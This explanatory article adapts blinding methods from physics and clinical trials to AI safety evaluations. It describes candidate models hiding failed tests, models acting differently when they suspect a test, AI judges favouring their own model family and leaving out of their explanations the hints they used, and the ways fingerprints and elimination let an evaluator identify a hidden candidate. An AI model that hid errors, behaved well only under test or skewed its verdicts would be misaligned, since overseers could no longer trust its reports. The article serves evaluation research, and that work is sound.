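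STAR also randomly dropped about 10 percent of the events so that analysts couldn't identify a file by its event count. Only two experts knew how the mixing worked, and they took no part in the blind analyses. The collaboration first rehearsed the procedure on data from gold collisions.

An evaluator agent could follow the same stages. It would tune its rubric on a shuffled pool of transcripts from the candidate and the reference, then check for broken runs in disguised batches of 50. At the rates above, a batch would average 0.6 concealments for the candidate and 1.5 for the reference, too few to tell the two apart reliably. A transcript's style may still hint at which of the two produced it, a clue that collision records don't contain.

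### Rules for opening the box

Physicists must not let a result influence when they reveal it. At STAR, review committees first examined the code and written procedures. Management set the unblinding date in advance, and the collaboration could move it earlier only if every blind analysis was ready. Reviewers later checked that the frozen code had produced the results. The muon collaboration required a unanimous decision to unblind. According to *New results from the Muon g-2 Experiment* (2023), its members met in Liverpool on 24 July, found no outstanding questions in the analyses, and all agreed to proceed.

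Automating the disclosure would also help in an AI evaluation. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024) reports using a script that removed the blinding, inserted the results into the manuscript and drew the plots without human intervention. A similar script could send the verdict to outside reviewers at the same moment the evaluator agent learned it, so the agent would have no chance to reconsider the exclusions in private.

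Rules vary on what analysts may change after they see the result. Junk and Lyons say that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without changing any step. Adam and colleagues allowed corrections only for arithmetic errors and unintended departures from the approved procedure, and required analysts to publish the erroneous result alongside the corrected one. Lyons describes an "unwritten rule" that physicists should change nothing unless people would think them stupid not to. His example of a justified change is a dark matter search in which every candidate event appeared at midnight on the first weekend of the month.

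Suppose opening the box reveals six concealments, two of them from runs with server timeouts. If the frozen code was meant to exclude timeouts but a bug prevented it, the agent can fix the bug and report both counts, six and four. If the plan had no rule about timeouts, the count stays at six and the candidate fails. Lyons's exception might apply if all six came from the same ten minutes, when the server was returning blank test results. The evaluator could then fix the fault and repeat the evaluation on fresh tasks, but it should still publish the original result.

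STAR's result shows why a strict rule can be uncomfortable. *Chiral magnetic effect in heavy ion collisions and beyond* (2022) recounts that STAR set its criteria in advance on the assumption that the two kinds of collision would have identical backgrounds. After unblinding, the physicists found that the collisions produced significantly different numbers of particles. STAR still reported that no signal had met its criteria. With a baseline corrected for the difference, the result was one to four standard deviations above expectations, depending on the details of the analysis.

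Something similar could happen in the 500-task evaluation if the candidate ran fewer tests than the reference. It would have fewer known failures to conceal, so it might pass a criterion based on concealments per task without being any more honest. The evaluator should report the pass under the original criterion, but also publish the rate per known failure and label it as a later analysis. Freezing the analysis prevents the evaluator from choosing the more convenient measure, but it can't ensure that the original measure was good.

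Even a careful blind analysis may need changes after outside review. In the hybrid calculation, the team made four changes after unblinding, including adding uncertainties in response to referees. It disclosed that the changes together raised the central value by 0.14 percent, much less than the result's uncertainty. Readers can judge a late change for themselves when they know its size and the reason for it.

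### Precise measurement or open search

In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) argues that physicists use the word "blind" for very different practices. In the strictest version, independent teams fix their analyses in advance and publish whatever they find. Other teams keep adjusting the analysis after unblinding, or look at part of the signal region beforehand because their predictions aren't good enough. Physicists often don't explain in their published papers which version they used. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) similarly notes that physicists talk about "opening the box" even for measurements that aren't strictly blind.

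Chekanov's more serious objection is that blinding works poorly in searches for unexpected effects. Physicists often look for new particles as small bumps on a smooth background, without knowing where a bump might appear. In some of these searches they can predict the background only to within a few percent, while the data can show deviations of a few tenths of a percent. Unblinding the data will then reveal discrepancies that have nothing to do with new particles, and the physicists will have to investigate them after seeing the data. Chekanov would rather look at the data without blinding, using standard selection rules written by people outside the search, and check any surprise thoroughly.

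He adds that traditional blinding has produced no unexpected discoveries beyond the standard model in recent decades. This is weak evidence against blinding, since there may have been nothing within reach to discover. He also concedes that it is hard to know how many false discoveries blinding has prevented. Roodman agrees that searches for bumps are difficult to blind, but thinks they may also be the most vulnerable to bias. He suggests setting the selection rules without looking for bumps whenever physicists can estimate the background independently.

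Safety testing includes both measurements and open searches. The 500-task evaluation is a measurement because it has a defined behaviour, a number and a limit, so the box and the discarded sample fit it well. An audit in which an agent explores many scenarios for anything alarming is an open search. Nobody can put scores in a box for a behaviour they haven't thought of, and an auditor confined to a frozen rubric could miss that behaviour.

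An open search can still be partly blind. STAR could mix its files without knowing where in the data a signal would appear. An auditor could likewise read shuffled transcripts from the candidate and the reference, record whatever looked strange, and only then learn which system produced each transcript. If the auditor found a new kind of concealment, it could define the behaviour and measure its rate on fresh tasks with the scores hidden.

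Chekanov's alternative is to check surprising results thoroughly after the fact, which is riskier in safety testing than in physics. Physicists who find a bump in their data usually hope it is real, so further checks may overturn the result they want. A developer whose model appears to conceal errors hopes the finding is a mistake. If the evaluator investigates only alarming results, it can correct false alarms but will miss every false pass.

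## Which parties in an evaluation can be blinded, and how to check that it worked

Several groups of people can bias a clinical trial in different ways, so researchers decide separately whether to blind each group. Patients who know they received the real drug may report feeling better because they expect to. Doctors who know which patients received it may give them extra care. An outcome assessor, who judges whether a patient has recovered, may see the recovery they hoped for. The statistician and the people who write the paper can also work without knowing which group received the drug.

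Performance bias is unequal treatment of the groups being compared, and detection bias is unequal assessment of them. In an AI evaluation, an evaluator agent introduces performance bias if it presses one candidate harder than another, and a judge introduces detection bias if it reads the same report differently depending on who wrote it.

### What blinding changed in clinical trials

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. They measured each treatment's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of failure (such as an unhealed wound) in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded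 assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, where blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.50, unblinded assessors would typically have found 0.32.

In the median trial, changing the unblinded verdict on 3 percent of patients would have removed this difference. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78 percent of patients, but the unblinded assessors recorded 35 percent fewer failures in the treated groups and only 18 percent fewer in the control groups. An AI judge can therefore agree with human reviewers in most cases and still be biased, if its disagreements mostly favour one system. If a judge missed 35 percent of concealments in the 500-task evaluation, a candidate at exactly the 2 percent limit would wrongly pass about 22 percent of the time, up from 2.8 percent.

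*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reached a different result with a much larger sample of 1,153 trials. It compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the equivalent of the 0.64 above was 1.01, meaning no average effect, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. Blinding patients or healthcare providers also had no average effect. But for patients who reported their own outcomes, the interval was 0.61 to 1.34, so a large bias remained possible.

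Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared verdicts on largely the same patients, while Moustgaard and colleagues compared separate trials, which can differ in many other ways. For example, unblinded trials may enrol a broader range of patients and supervise treatment less closely, which could make the treatment look less effective and cancel out the bias. Some assessors in the "blinded" trials may also have worked out which treatment patients had received. However, Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 21 trials were not typical, since most tested surgery or other procedures and 17 had highly subjective outcomes.

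A later review supports a moderate effect. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined three studies covering 83 trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and found a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). They also looked for studies on blinding analysts and manuscript writers, but their breakdown of the 47 studies they found lists none. The case for blinding an analyst therefore rests on reasoning, as it does in physics.

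Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same cases is the better method here, and it is much cheaper with AI. Few trials can pay for two sets of assessors, but an evaluator can run the same AI judge twice on all 500 transcripts, once with the candidate's name and once without, and count the verdicts that change.

### The roles in an AI evaluation

| Party | Nearest role in a trial | What to hide from it | Work this rules out |
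|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Patient | That it is being tested | Asking it about the test during the tasks |
| Scenario writer | Clinician | The candidate's name, developer and past results | Aiming scenarios at its known weaknesses |
| Judge | Outcome assessor | The candidate's name and developer | Using knowledge of its habits to interpret a report |
| Analyst | Statistician | Which scores belong to which system | Tracing a fault to one system's setup |
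| Person deciding on release | No close equivalent | The count, until the analysis is frozen | Stopping early because of an alarming result |

A scenario writer is fairly easy to blind because it can finish its work before the candidate sees a task. But if the developer's last model concealed errors mostly in long tasks, a blinded writer won't know to write long tasks. One solution is to give the writer an unlabelled list of weaknesses found in many systems and test every candidate for all of them. An auditor that converses with the candidate is harder to blind, since the candidate's replies may reveal its identity.

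Blinding an analyst makes technical faults harder to diagnose. In Anthropic's first Petri comparison, an analyst who saw only the labels "System A" and "System B" would have noticed the malformed tool calls but couldn't have connected them to the outside service. An engineer who never sees the scores could investigate such faults instead.

The person deciding on release has to know which system is being evaluated, because the decision depends on who will use it and what safeguards it will have. But they don't need to see the count while the evaluator agent is still deciding what to exclude. Somebody else would then need the authority to stop the evaluation if the candidate did something dangerous.

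### A blind evaluator and an unsuspecting system

An evaluator wants to hide from the system under test that it is being tested, whereas patients in a placebo-controlled trial know they are in a trial but not which treatment they are receiving. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* uses "situational awareness" for a model's ability to work out and use information about its deployment setting. A candidate with this ability might recognise the 500 tasks as a test and report its errors more honestly than it would in deployment.

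Blinding the judge doesn't stop a candidate from behaving differently when it suspects a test. Even if the judge scored all 500 transcripts correctly, the candidate could still pass because of behaviour it shows only in tests. Conversely, a candidate that suspects nothing may behave as usual but have its transcripts scored by a biased judge. An evaluation needs to check for each problem separately.

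Making a test convincing to the candidate can also conflict with hiding the candidate's identity from the judge. An evaluator might copy the instructions the candidate would receive in a real product, which often include the candidate's name. The pipeline would then have to remove the name before the judge saw the transcript.

### Lost context and staged blinding

The main drawback of blinding is that an evaluator with less context may miss or misread a fault. Medical researchers face this too. Hróbjartsson and colleagues considered whether differences between assessors could explain their results, such as one examining a wound directly while the other saw only a photograph. They found no clear sign of this, but a blinded assessment isn't automatically more accurate.

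Suppose the candidate's developer knows that its models sometimes mark failing tests as "skipped". A judge who knew this would check every skipped test, but a blinded judge might accept "38 passed, 2 skipped" as an honest report, which could lead to a false pass. Missing context can also cause false alarms. If a software fault hid two failures from the candidate, its report would omit them honestly, but a judge unaware of the fault might flag the omission as concealment.

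The usual reply is that blinding can be staged. The judge first scores every transcript blind, and the pipeline locks those scores. The judge then gets the missing context and can propose changes with reasons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues used a related approach in their own review. Their raters judged how subjective each trial's outcome was from copies of the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out, so the results couldn't influence the ratings.

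The second stage is the weak point, because the judge could use the context to excuse just enough concealments for the candidate to pass. But an engineer can often provide the context without naming the candidate, for example by telling the judge that the software didn't display certain failures. The judge should then apply that fact to all 500 transcripts, and the engineer should choose which facts to pass on without seeing the scores.

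Some facts reveal which system is being evaluated, such as its use of a tool that only one company makes. Under a cautious rule, evidence found after unblinding could turn a pass into a fail, but turning a fail into a pass would require a new blinded test. This rule would fail some safe systems, but it would make it harder for an unsafe system to pass.

### Bang's blinding index

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking the blinded party to guess what was hidden. Suppose the judge scores shuffled transcripts from the candidate and a reference model, then guesses which of the two produced each one. These are the two arms of the comparison. On 100 of the candidate's transcripts, it guesses right 60 times, guesses wrong 25 times and answers "don't know" 15 times. An index that the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004 gives

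index = (right − wrong) / all answers = (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. It is zero when right and wrong guesses balance. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 as a strict cut-off for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, though both are rules of thumb. The judge's index of 0.35 exceeds both. But with only 100 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.18 to 0.52, which includes both cut-offs, so more guesses would be needed to be sure that the index exceeds either.

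The index for one arm can mislead. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Most patients in both arms believed they had received the real treatment. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for treating such cases as failures of blinding. Adding the indices for the two arms largely solves this, and here the sum is only 0.19. If the judge in the evaluation also scored 0.35 on the reference's transcripts, the sum would be 0.70, which would mean the judge could clearly tell the two systems apart.

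"Don't know" answers are also ambiguous. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that people who have a suspicion may still choose this answer to seem balanced, and an AI judge trained to hedge might do the same. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, a Swiss trial, one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, which left Bang's index undefined. Researchers can ask for a guess anyway. When a statin trial did this, 124 of the 246 undecided patients who gave an answer guessed correctly, almost half, so they probably had no idea.

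A low blinding index doesn't rule out some recognition. In a 2023 trial, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made an initial interpretation. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, which Muñoz Laguna and colleagues classify as random guessing. But about 44 percent of the answers were "don't know", and 57 percent of the 1,975 guesses were right. With that many guesses, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

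With an AI judge, researchers can ask a separate copy to guess the system, so that guessing doesn't affect the scores. The index measures only whether the judge can identify the system. A judge may recognise a candidate and still score it fairly, so researchers still need to compare scores with and without names.

### More than two candidates

Bang's index assumes two arms, where a random guess is as likely to be right as wrong. With four candidates, random guesses are right about a quarter of the time, which gives an index of about −0.5. A judge that was right half the time, twice as often as chance, would score zero and appear perfectly blinded.

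A simple adaptation is to give wrong guesses less weight. For *k* equally common candidates,

adapted index = (right − wrong / (*k* − 1)) / all answers

Random guessing then gives zero again, and a perfect record still gives 1. For four candidates, 60 right answers, 25 wrong and 15 "don't know" would give about 0.52. This is higher than 0.35 because 60 percent right is further above chance when there are four candidates. A judge that named the same candidate every time would score 1 for that candidate and −0.33 for each of the others, so researchers should also check the average across candidates, which would be zero for this judge.

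A trial published in 1984 shows why the adaptation matters. Trial coordinators guessed whether patients with alcoholism had received a low dose of the drug disulfiram, a high dose or a vitamin. For the low-dose group, they guessed right 41 times, guessed wrong 96 times and answered "don't know" 44 times. The original formula would give −0.30, which would suggest that something had systematically misled them, while the adapted one gives −0.04.

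Muñoz Laguna and colleagues combined the two doses, because Bang's index doesn't handle three arms, and obtained an index of 0.43 for the patients who received the drug. The coordinators could often recognise the drug but not the low dose. An AI judge might similarly recognise a developer's models without identifying which one produced the text. Researchers concerned about family favouritism should therefore calculate the index for each developer's models as a group, as well as for each candidate.

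### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The research institute AVERI tested the model on unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

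The pilot used a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts data in memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it. In the procedure described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), each side first checks a signed record of the software running in the enclave. The developer then uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the prompts, and both approve the code before it runs. In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the outputs.

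The main purpose of hiding the test questions was to prevent contamination, in which questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to behave safely only on those tasks. Hiding the weights protects the developer's intellectual property and has little to do with bias.

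This is different from blinding in a clinical trial. AVERI's staff knew they were scoring a Google model, so any bias for or against Google could have affected their judgement. Gemini could also have recognised that it was being tested, even though the prompts were secret and it had not seen them before.

This kind of secrecy also has drawbacks. A developer that can't see the prompts or responses can't point out a faulty question or a scoring error. Some safety tests need access to the weights, for example to examine a model's internal activity. Trask and colleagues see enclaves as a way to test models rigorously without handing over the weights, but they report only a prompt-based test.

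The pilot's guarantees were also incomplete. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's proprietary code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the record of the enclave's software. Still, it went further than a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used only public assets, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that developed the software for both the trial and the pilot.

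An enclave could also support identity blinding. It could run the candidate and a reference model on the same secret prompts, return the responses in random order under coded labels, and release the key only after the evaluator has locked the scores.

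## How an AI evaluator can infer which system it is testing

A secure enclave can replace a candidate's name with a label, but other features of a transcript may still reveal which candidate wrote it. In the 500-task evaluation, the judge sees the candidate's code, its report to the user and perhaps a log of its actions. An evaluator agent sees more because it also handles the files, instructions and schedule.

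### Cues in the transcript and around it

Style and wording are the most obvious cues. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the source of AI-written texts and explain their answers. The models associated GPT with hedged claims and a missing Oxford comma, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), a classifier reached 89 percent accuracy mainly because GPT-5.2 kept writing one phrase, "not verifiable as stated".

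A system's opinions and characteristic errors can identify it even if its prose is bland. If a developer's earlier models usually counted skipped tests as passed, a judge that knows this may recognise the same error in the candidate.

Refusals differ between systems too. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked models whether they had written particular code samples. GPT-5 never said yes and declined to answer 5 to 10 percent of the time, usually explaining that it couldn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes at most 6 percent of the time, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually said yes. Refusals are hard to disguise because they are often what a safety test measures.

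Some systems state their identity. During testing for *When Roles Fail*, Gemini models sometimes described themselves as "a large language model trained by Google". Removing names from the prompt did not prevent this.

Technical traces such as response speed, file formats and the way a system calls its tools can reveal which system is being tested. The coding model Codestral sometimes left a stray formatting marker in its answers. GPT-5 identified Codestral's code 72 percent of the time when the marker was there and 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, when it wasn't. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, replaces directory names with codes and hides the cost per token from its judges, since prices can reveal the vendor.

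The evaluator's pipeline can add clues about which system is being tested. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored between 86 and 99 percent from the order alone.

The task context can reveal which system is being tested before the evaluator reads any transcripts. An agent working in a developer's account two weeks before an announced launch can probably guess what it is testing. Desai and colleagues found in an early run that the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when identifying a text the account holder had written, and they mostly avoided such tools afterwards.

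Finally, an evaluator may know about existing models from its training data, which contains their outputs and descriptions of their typical behavior. This knowledge helps it interpret the other cues.

### How much of a fingerprint survives editing

A model's fingerprint is a set of features that occur naturally in its output. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fingerprint from a watermark, which someone embeds deliberately.

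In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how well fingerprints survive editing. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from one model in each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a simple statistical classifier on answers labelled with their source, then tested it on answers to prompts it hadn't seen. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

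The classifier could use layout and punctuation, grammar and vocabulary, particular words and character sequences, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Using all of these, it identified the source of a raw answer 81.4 percent of the time.

| Version of the answer | Layout and punctuation only | Words and character sequences only | All features combined |
|---|---|---|---|
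| Raw | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Formatting and the opening and closing words removed | 41.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased by a language model | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped of all these surface features | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

Even after the heaviest editing, the classifier was right more than four times as often as chance. Removing surface features made layout much less useful, but word choice still carried most of the identifying information.

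Related models were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the classifier's accuracy on raw answers ranged from 61 to 72 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", didn't always make the two hard to distinguish. The classifier told student from teacher 75 percent of the time for a Llama pair, 78 percent for a Gemma pair and 99.6 percent for a Mistral pair.

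Some differences between models don't come from their data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models on identical data with identical settings apart from the random seed. A classifier still identified which model wrote a text about 46 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. The classifier needed a million texts from each model to learn the difference, so this method is unlikely to help a judge with 500 transcripts.

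Accuracy also depends on the task. In one test by Modarres and colleagues, it was 95 percent for arguments and advice, but 36 percent for rewriting a given text and 39 percent for combining given sources. A report on a test run has to describe fixed facts, so it may reveal less about its author than an essay would.

Seeing several systems' answers to the same prompt makes it easier to identify which system wrote each one. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all eight answers to a prompt from each answer's embedding, leaving only what was distinctive about each, the accuracy of identification from embeddings rose from 66.0 to 83.8 percent. Showing the judge one transcript at a time therefore probably reveals less about a system's identity than showing the candidate's and reference's transcripts side by side.

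High accuracy can also depend on how researchers collected the answers. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, used a classifier to identify which of five commercial systems had written an answer. Given the first 800 characters, it was right 97.8 percent of the time. With formatting statistics alone, accuracy was 95.8 percent. In one part of the data, a length limit had cut off 83 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's answers mid-sentence but only 0.5 percent of those from the search service Perplexity. Cutting every answer to 800 characters removed that clue. When Żatuchin applied the classifier to answers collected with a different setup, it attributed none of Grok's 120 answers to Grok.

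### How evidence accumulates over many transcripts

Weak cues become much more informative when an evaluator knows that many transcripts came from the same system. Suppose it guesses the source of each transcript separately and takes the majority verdict. If each guess between two systems is right with probability *p*, and the guesses are independent, then for an odd number *n* of transcripts

*P*(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

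where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* transcripts from *n*. The table applies this to the hardest and easiest Llama pairs. For the eight families, the evaluator picks the most frequent guess, ties go to a random choice, and wrong guesses fall evenly on the other seven families.

| Transcripts from the same system | Hardest Llama pair | Easiest Llama pair | Eight families, after the heaviest editing |
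|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 72% | 56% |
| 5 | 70% | 86% | 83% |
| 25 | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| 101 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, an evaluator with all 500 transcripts would almost certainly identify the system, even if a single transcript told it little.

The independence assumption is too strong, though, because transcripts from similar tasks share many features. The twenty-fifth transcript therefore adds less information than the first. A classifier that has learned a false association will also repeat its mistake, and more transcripts will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

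A pipeline can limit this accumulation by sending each transcript to a fresh copy of the judge, with no memory of the other transcripts and no label that links them. The drawback is that the judge can't detect patterns across transcripts. It might treat one report's omission of a failing test as an oversight, when the same kind of omission in forty reports would suggest concealment.

### Whether language models can name the source themselves

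Those figures come from classifiers that researchers trained on hundreds of labelled answers from each system, and a judge normally receives no such training. An evaluator agent with access to the reference model's transcripts and a programming environment could train a classifier itself, but it would have to do so deliberately.

Earlier research on whether models can recognise their own writing is mixed. The 2024 work on news summaries found that they sometimes could, but another study, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), concluded that models simply picked the answer they thought was best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely claimed any text as their own.

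Recent frontier models do far better, at least with prose. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write short stories, news articles and op-eds. They showed other models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving them examples, tools or a list of candidates. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory 99.8 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 59 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 29 percent. For texts from the other eight laboratories, even Fable 5.2 was right only 35 percent of the time.

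Barkhordar and Thapa found almost no such ability with code. They showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written the solution. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own code and on other models' code, was between 49 and 58 percent. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, they mostly picked the longer or better-documented one, so models that wrote long solutions appeared to recognise their own work.

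Some judges could tell two systems apart but swapped their names. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick out Claude Opus 4.6's code from pairs in which the other sample was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right only 7.8 percent of the time. It may have treated documentation as a sign of Claude's code. Claude Haiku 4.5 does write documentation, but Opus 4.6 rarely did in this experiment.

Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Barkhordar and Thapa's models were mostly small or fast ones, and their solutions to the main set of problems averaged only 7 to 20 lines. Desai and colleagues tested newer, more capable models on prose, where an author has more freedom. The 500-task evaluation involves both code and a prose report, so the report may be easier to recognise than the code. Neither study tested transcripts like these, so an evaluator would have to measure recognition directly,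 for example with Bang's index.

Hiding names may change little if judges react to style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judges showed self-preference even when the names were hidden, and showing the names reduced it slightly, by about 8 percent. This is consistent with judges responding to style or reasoning, but it doesn't prove that they consciously identified the author.

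A judge's explanation does not reliably show whether the judge used such a cue. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often changed their verdicts when a prompt included hints about where an answer came from, but their explanations almost never mentioned the hints.

### Identifying an unfamiliar release

An evaluator may be unable to recognize an unreleased candidate, because the candidate's outputs can't be in the evaluator's training data. Desai and colleagues' results partly support this. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64 percent of texts from the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

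But an evaluator usually doesn't need to name the exact model. Opus 5.5 could identify the laboratory behind texts from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although both came out after it did. Trained classifiers can also generalise to new versions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier identified the source with 74 percent accuracy when both the model version and the type of text were new to it.

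An evaluator can then identify the candidate by elimination. If the writing resembles one developer's models but doesn't match any version the evaluator knows, the candidate is probably that developer's new release. Comparison with a reference model makes this easier, because an evaluator that recognises the reference knows the other system is the candidate. GPT-5.3-Codex may have used elimination in a test that paired code by Gemini 2.5 Flash with code by GPT-5. It identified Gemini's code 76 percent of the time, but Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that it may have recognised the style of GPT-5, its sibling, instead of Gemini's.

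An evaluator that works by elimination can also identify the wrong system. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89 percent of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs. A Claude judge that favours its own family might therefore favour a competitor's model that writes like Claude.

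### What happened when researchers disguised the author

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising an answer's author makes a judge fairer. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers, including pairs in which one answer was its own. Mahbub and Feng focused on harmful self-preference, where the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. They asked every judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded inconsistent verdicts.

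Researchers first replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms chosen by another model. All five judges became less likely to prefer their own wrong answers and less able to recognise them as their own. The same happened with four additional judges. Mistral Small 24B, for example, chose the correct answer in 33.5 percent of the harmful cases, up from 26.8 percent.

Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had worked simply by making the answers worse. The judges' preferences changed much less when they assessed the same altered answers written by other models, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples.

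It is less clear that the judges became fairer because they recognised their own answers less often. For the four additional judges, self-recognition across all cases fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while accuracy in harmful cases rose by 3 to 7 points. Mistral Small initially recognised its own answers only 8 percent of the time.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-preference and self-recognition rose.

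Mahbub and Feng explain this by arguing that a judge can favour an answer because of its style or because it agrees with the content. Once both answers have the same style, only the content distinguishes them, so the judge chooses the answer it believes, which is usually the one it gave before. They call this "shared belief".

To separate the influence of style from that of belief, the researchers attached the judge's own explanation to the other model's choice, and vice versa. The three larger judges became more likely to accept the other model's correct choice when it came with the judge's own explanation, so style seems to matter independently of belief. However, the paraphrasing experiment altered only the other model's answer, so any loss of clarity could also have counted against that answer.

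Hiding a system's identity better won't correct bias that comes from beliefs the judge shares with the system, because that bias doesn't depend on knowing which system is being tested. Control transcripts that people have already checked could expose the judge's mistakes.

### What each countermeasure hides, and what evidence it destroys

Rewriting the transcripts only partly hides their style. Desai and colleagues tested this on human authors, using Gemini 4 Argon to disguise their writing. The success rate for identifying who wrote private peer reviews fell from about 41 percent to 15 percent. For short stories, Argon's own success rate fell only from 18.6 to 15.8 percent. Rewriting can also introduce a new bias if the rewriting model is from the same model family as the judge, because every transcript may then sound familiar to the judge.

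In a test of concealment, the exact wording is often the evidence. A rewriting model might change "most tests pass" to "the tests pass", which is a more serious omission, or to "some tests still fail", which is an honest disclosure. If rewriting turned one concealment in ten into a disclosure, it would cause false passes as often as a judge that missed one concealment in ten.

Milder editing loses less information. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) removes formatting and stylistic markers "where possible" before judging, and the pipeline could standardise quotation marks, dashes and headings without changing any words. In code, Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations and renamed local variables. The programs passed the same tests as before, but ten of twelve repeated recognition results fell to around chance,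 and Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for its own code over DeepSeek's disappeared. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs. An evaluator should keep comments such as "this test still fails, skip it for now", even if they help to identify the candidate, because they may be the best evidence that it had noticed an error.

Structured outputs, such as a form for the number of tests run, passed and failed, leave less room for style, but a field for failures nudges the candidate to disclose them. It is safer to let the candidate write freely and have a separate model extract the facts. The judge then loses the tone and the ambiguous phrases, and the extracting model still sees the original style, so its bias could affect which facts it records.

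Decoys are transcripts from other systems, mixed in with the candidate's. They leave the candidate's transcripts unchanged, but the evaluator has to do extra runs, and all the systems have to use the same setup so that technical traces don't reveal the candidate. If every decoy comes from a well-known model, the judge can still identify the candidate by elimination. Other unreleased versions of the candidate make better decoys because they would hide which version is due for release. They wouldn't hide which company made it, so they wouldn't prevent a judge from favouring models from its own family.

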